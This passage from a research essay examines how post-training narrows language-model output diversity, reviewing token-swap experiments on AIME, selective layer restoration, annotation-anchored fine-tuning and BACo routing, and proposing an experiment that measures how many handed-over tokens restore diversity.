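Jensen-Shannon divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to ln 2, about 0.69. It was near zero at over 98% of positions for SimpleRL and over 83% for DAPO.

The swapping experiment works as follows:

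1. One model writes the answer by default.
2. At every position, the program computes the divergence between the two models.
3. If it exceeds a threshold, the other model supplies that token.
4. After a fixed number of interventions, the default model finishes alone.

The researchers ran the swap in both directions on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, with 32 answers per problem. The table shows how many tokens the swap changed per answer, their share of the answer, and the accuracy before and after.

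| Training, test year | Trained model's tokens put into base text | Accuracy | Base model's tokens put into trained text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL, 2024 | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% to over 25% | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% to under 8.3% |
| SimpleRL, 2025 | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3% to over 14% | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7% to under 4% |
| DAPO, 2024 | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% to over 44% | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% to under 8.5% |
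| DAPO, 2025 | 230 (6.5%) | 5.0% to over 33% | 181 (9.9%) | 32.0% to under 4.5% |

Changing between 1.5% and about 10% of the tokens was enough to gain or lose nearly all of the effect of training. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of interventions grew, so the gains didn't depend on a single token or on the opening alone. This is strong evidence that a small share of tokens can account for most of a difference between two models, although 280 tokens is still a lot to change in one answer.

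However, the researchers measured the difference in accuracy and didn't measure diversity. Recovering accuracy with a few tokens doesn't show that a few tokens would also recover diversity, because the same swap can raise one and lower the other. Suppose that ten attempts at a problem use five different methods, only one of which works. If the trained model supplies the token that selects the working method every time, accuracy rises to 100% and the number of methods falls to one.

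The type of training also matters. In the Olmo 3 stage study, supervised fine-tuning removed far more diversity than reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model. The Qwen team found that supervised fine-tuning of the same 32B model changed many more positions than reinforcement learning did, with higher divergence throughout the answer. The clearest evidence for sparse changes therefore comes from reinforcement learning, which may remove little diversity. That evidence may not carry over to a chat model trained on millions of example answers.

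The study also shows that a rank count can miss differences between the models. At about 30% of the positions where the divergence exceeded 0.1, the trained model and the base model had the same top token. For example, both models rank Maine first as the summer destination, but the divergence there is 0.27.

The important tokens also did not form a recognisable type, so a list of stylistic words would be a poor guide to which tokens matter for mathematics. They included common function words, reasoning terms and pieces of equations. "The" was a frequent high-divergence token even though the models' predictions agreed at most of its occurrences. The base tokens that replaced the trained model's were mostly reasonable choices, sometimes interchangeable to a human reader, but together they still ruined the solution.

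### The layer account

Researchers can also put part of the base model back into the aligned one instead of changing tokens. In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026) propose that the loss of diversity sits in particular layers, the stages a language model runs in sequence to compute each token. Their method, Selective Layer Restoration, replaces a block of consecutive layers in the aligned model with the same layers from the base model. This produces a single model that runs at the usual speed.

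They chose the block with a simple task in which the model outputs one random digit or letter from a range, such as an integer from 0 to 5. Quality is the total probability that the model gives to valid characters, and diversity is the entropy among those characters. For each model, they tested the possible blocks, discarded those with less than 90% of the aligned model's quality, and took the most diverse of the rest. With layers numbered from zero, the selected blocks were layers 12 to 17 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, 17 to 27 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B, and 12 to 27 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B.

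Restoring the same layers also increased diversity on other tasks. On poems, stories and jokes, the average distance in meaning between answers rose by 42.5%, while quality ratings given by a language model fell by 2.1%. On questions with many right answers, such as naming a US national park, the share of known answers that appeared at least once rose by 169.5%, while the share of answers that were correct fell by 1.8%. Restoring the same number of layers at the start of the network had little effect, so the result depends on which layers are restored.

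"Particular layers" overstates how localized the Qwen result is, since the block covers more than half of the network. The comparisons also leave out the original base models, so the percentages don't measure how much of the lost diversity returned. The experiments cover only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

Even if the loss of diversity is located in certain layers, it could show up at only a few tokens. The restored layers help compute every token, but restoring them might barely change most token distributions while making the one for the summer destination much broader. The digit task favors this possibility because the whole choice is made in one token. Comparing the restored model with the aligned one position by position would show where the variety returns, but Zhang and colleagues did not report such a comparison.

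A successful restoration doesn't prove that those layers caused the loss either. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, changing only the final matrix reproduced the aligned model's narrow distributions at the start of an answer. Several parts of a network may be able to produce or undo the same narrowing.

### The training-data account

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, trace the loss to the examples used in supervised fine-tuning. They separate what an answer is about, z, from how the model words it:

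P(y | x) = Σ R(z | x) · Q(y | x, z), summed over meanings z

R is the distribution of meanings for a prompt, and Q is the distribution of texts that express a given meaning. Developers want fine-tuning to improve Q. But ordinary fine-tuning imitates complete answers, so it also copies R from the examples. If most example stories are about a kind girl in a village, the model learns both to write well and to write about kind girls in villages.

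Springer and colleagues tested this idea in a controlled experiment. They fine-tuned 2.5B-parameter models on sets of about 200,000 short stories. The sets were the same size, but each was spread evenly over 5, 14 or 48 topics. After standard fine-tuning, models trained on more diverse topics also wrote stories on more diverse topics. The same happened when the researchers varied the narrator's persona instead of the topic. Because they changed the range of meanings deliberately, this is better causal evidence than a comparison of finished models.

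Their remedy, annotation-anchored training, adds short labels to the pretraining text, such as "LOCATION: Baghdad" or "TOPIC: family relationships". During fine-tuning, labels also precede each example answer, but the training loss excludes nearly all of them. The model therefore learns to write a good answer for given labels without learning which labels are most common in the fine-tuning data. Given a prompt, the model samples labels and then writes an answer that fits them, and the user sees only the answer.

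The table gives the average entropy of eight story attributes, including genre, location and the main character's name. The last column shows what share of the gap between the base model and standard fine-tuning the method closed.

| Model size | Base model | Standard fine-tuning | Annotation-anchored | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
| 1B | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
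| 2.5B | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

The paper highlights the 85%, the best of the three results. Average scores on standard knowledge and reasoning tests stayed within about 1.5 points of those from ordinary fine-tuning. However, the models are small, and some of the variety may be incoherence. For example, one sample story opens with soaring crime followed by a sudden decline in the medical field.

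In one of the paper's control tests, the 2.5B model wrote its answer without sampling labels first, and its score dropped from 8.30 to 7.01, close to the 6.88 of standard fine-tuning. Almost all of the recovered diversity therefore came from the short passage of labels before the answer. This supports the idea that a small number of tokens can control most of the variety in meaning. But the labels are content tokens that name topics, places and people, and the model had learned to use them in pretraining. The test doesn't show that changing a few words of an ordinary chat model's answer would have the same effect.

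The data account also suggests that the number of tokens involved depends on the task. A narrow range of meanings shows up in the words that reveal what an answer means. Those words may be a single place name in a travel suggestion, but in a story they may include the hero's name, the setting and every turn of the plot, as in the invented case with 20 details. This would fit BACo's results, which were weakest on stories.

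The training stage that causes most of the loss of diversity varies between models. Yang and colleagues measured the branching factor on stories at successive stages of one training pipeline. Supervised fine-tuning lowered it from 4.05 to 2.35, and preference optimisation then lowered it only to 2.17. In Olmo 2, however, the larger drop came from supervised fine-tuning in the 7B model and from preference optimisation in the 13B model.

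### What BACo adds

BACo always takes the first word of an answer from the aligned model, yet its answers still vary more in meaning than the aligned model's. This counts against the strongest claim about openings, that an aligned-style start is enough by itself to remove the diversity. If that were true, the base model would have little variety left by the time BACo used it. The sample answers to "Name one reputed job" illustrate this more clearly, because they varied even after the aligned model's full opening, "One reputed job is".

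A weaker version of the claim may still be true, in which the answers narrow early but later handoffs to the base model can reverse the narrowing. One word is a very short opening, and BACo uses the base model most heavily soon afterwards, so the base model can change direction before an aligned-style introduction is complete. A longer opening might narrow the answers more. BACo also keeps returning to the base model, whereas Fortier and colleagues supplied one fixed opening and let the base model write everything else.

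Yang and colleagues' random-token experiment suggests how such a reversal could work. Unexpected text broadened the next distributions in both aligned and base models. A base model's choice of Utah, which the aligned model gave a probability of 0.01, may likewise broaden what the aligned model writes next. Yang and colleagues describe the broadening as local and temporary, which would explain why a method needs repeated handoffs. Nobody has measured whether single words from a base model have this effect.

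Chenghao Yang is the first author of the branching-factor paper and a joint first author of the BACo paper, and his dissertation, *Beyond Surface Alignment*, includes both as chapters. Wang and colleagues also cite the branching-factor work when they argue that uncertain positions are good places to add variety. Agreement between the papers is therefore weaker support than agreement between separate groups would be. Their results also differ on openings, so a direct test would be more useful than citing either paper again.

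### The missing experiment

No study described here has changed tokens by type and position and then measured diversity of meaning at equal quality. BACo's comparison of routers comes closest. Its function-word router left function words to the aligned model but still raised semantic Coverage well above that model's, which suggests most of the loss isn't in those words. But random switching scored slightly higher. The routers also gave the base model different numbers of tokens in different parts of the answer, and Coverage combines results at many levels of quality.

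A suitable experiment could use one base-aligned pair, with the aligned model writing by default. On each run, the base model would supply the same small number of tokens, say five, from one of these groups:

- stylistic tokens in the first ten words
- content tokens in the first ten words
- stylistic tokens later in the answer
- content tokens later in the answer
- tokens at random positions

Some short answers won't contain five tokens of every type, so the prompts would have to call for answers of at least a few sentences. The program also has to classify each token before either model writes it. It could use both models' top predictions and skip positions where the predictions belong to different types. It should count every position where the base model samples the token, even if that token is also the aligned model's top prediction. *Sparse but Critical* leaves such positions out of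 its counts, which makes sense for accuracy, but sampling from the base model at one position can restore variety across ten answers even if three of them still say Maine.

For each group, the researchers would sample ten answers per prompt, count the distinct meanings among acceptable answers, and adjust the sampling settings until average quality matched. The share of diversity restored would be

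ρ = (D_few − D_aligned) / (D_many − D_aligned)

D_few is the count with five tokens handed over, D_aligned is the aligned model's count, and D_many is the highest count that unrestricted switching reaches at the same quality. The base model alone would be a poor reference because many of its answers are unusable.

Suppose the aligned model gives 2 acceptable meanings in ten answers and unrestricted switching gives 6. If switching at only five early stylistic tokens gives 5, then ρ is 75%, and the popular account of openings is largely right for those prompts. If switching at those tokens still gives 2 but switching at five content tokens gives 5, then a few content tokens account for most of the loss. If no such group gives more than 3, the loss is spread over many tokens, and a router that makes only a few handoffs can't recover most of it.

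A second test would isolate the effect of aligned wording in the opening. The base model would continue alone from an aligned-style opening in some runs and from a neutral opening of the same length in others. Any opening narrows what follows, and one that commits the model to answering also reduces advertisements. Both openings would do this, so a difference in the number of distinct acceptable meanings could be attributed to the aligned wording.

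With 100 prompts, the five groups and the two reference systems would need 7,000 answers, not counting any runs to match quality. Generating them would take far less computation than training a diversity router. The prompts should include both short recommendations and stories, because the result could easily be 75% on travel suggestions and 5% on plots.
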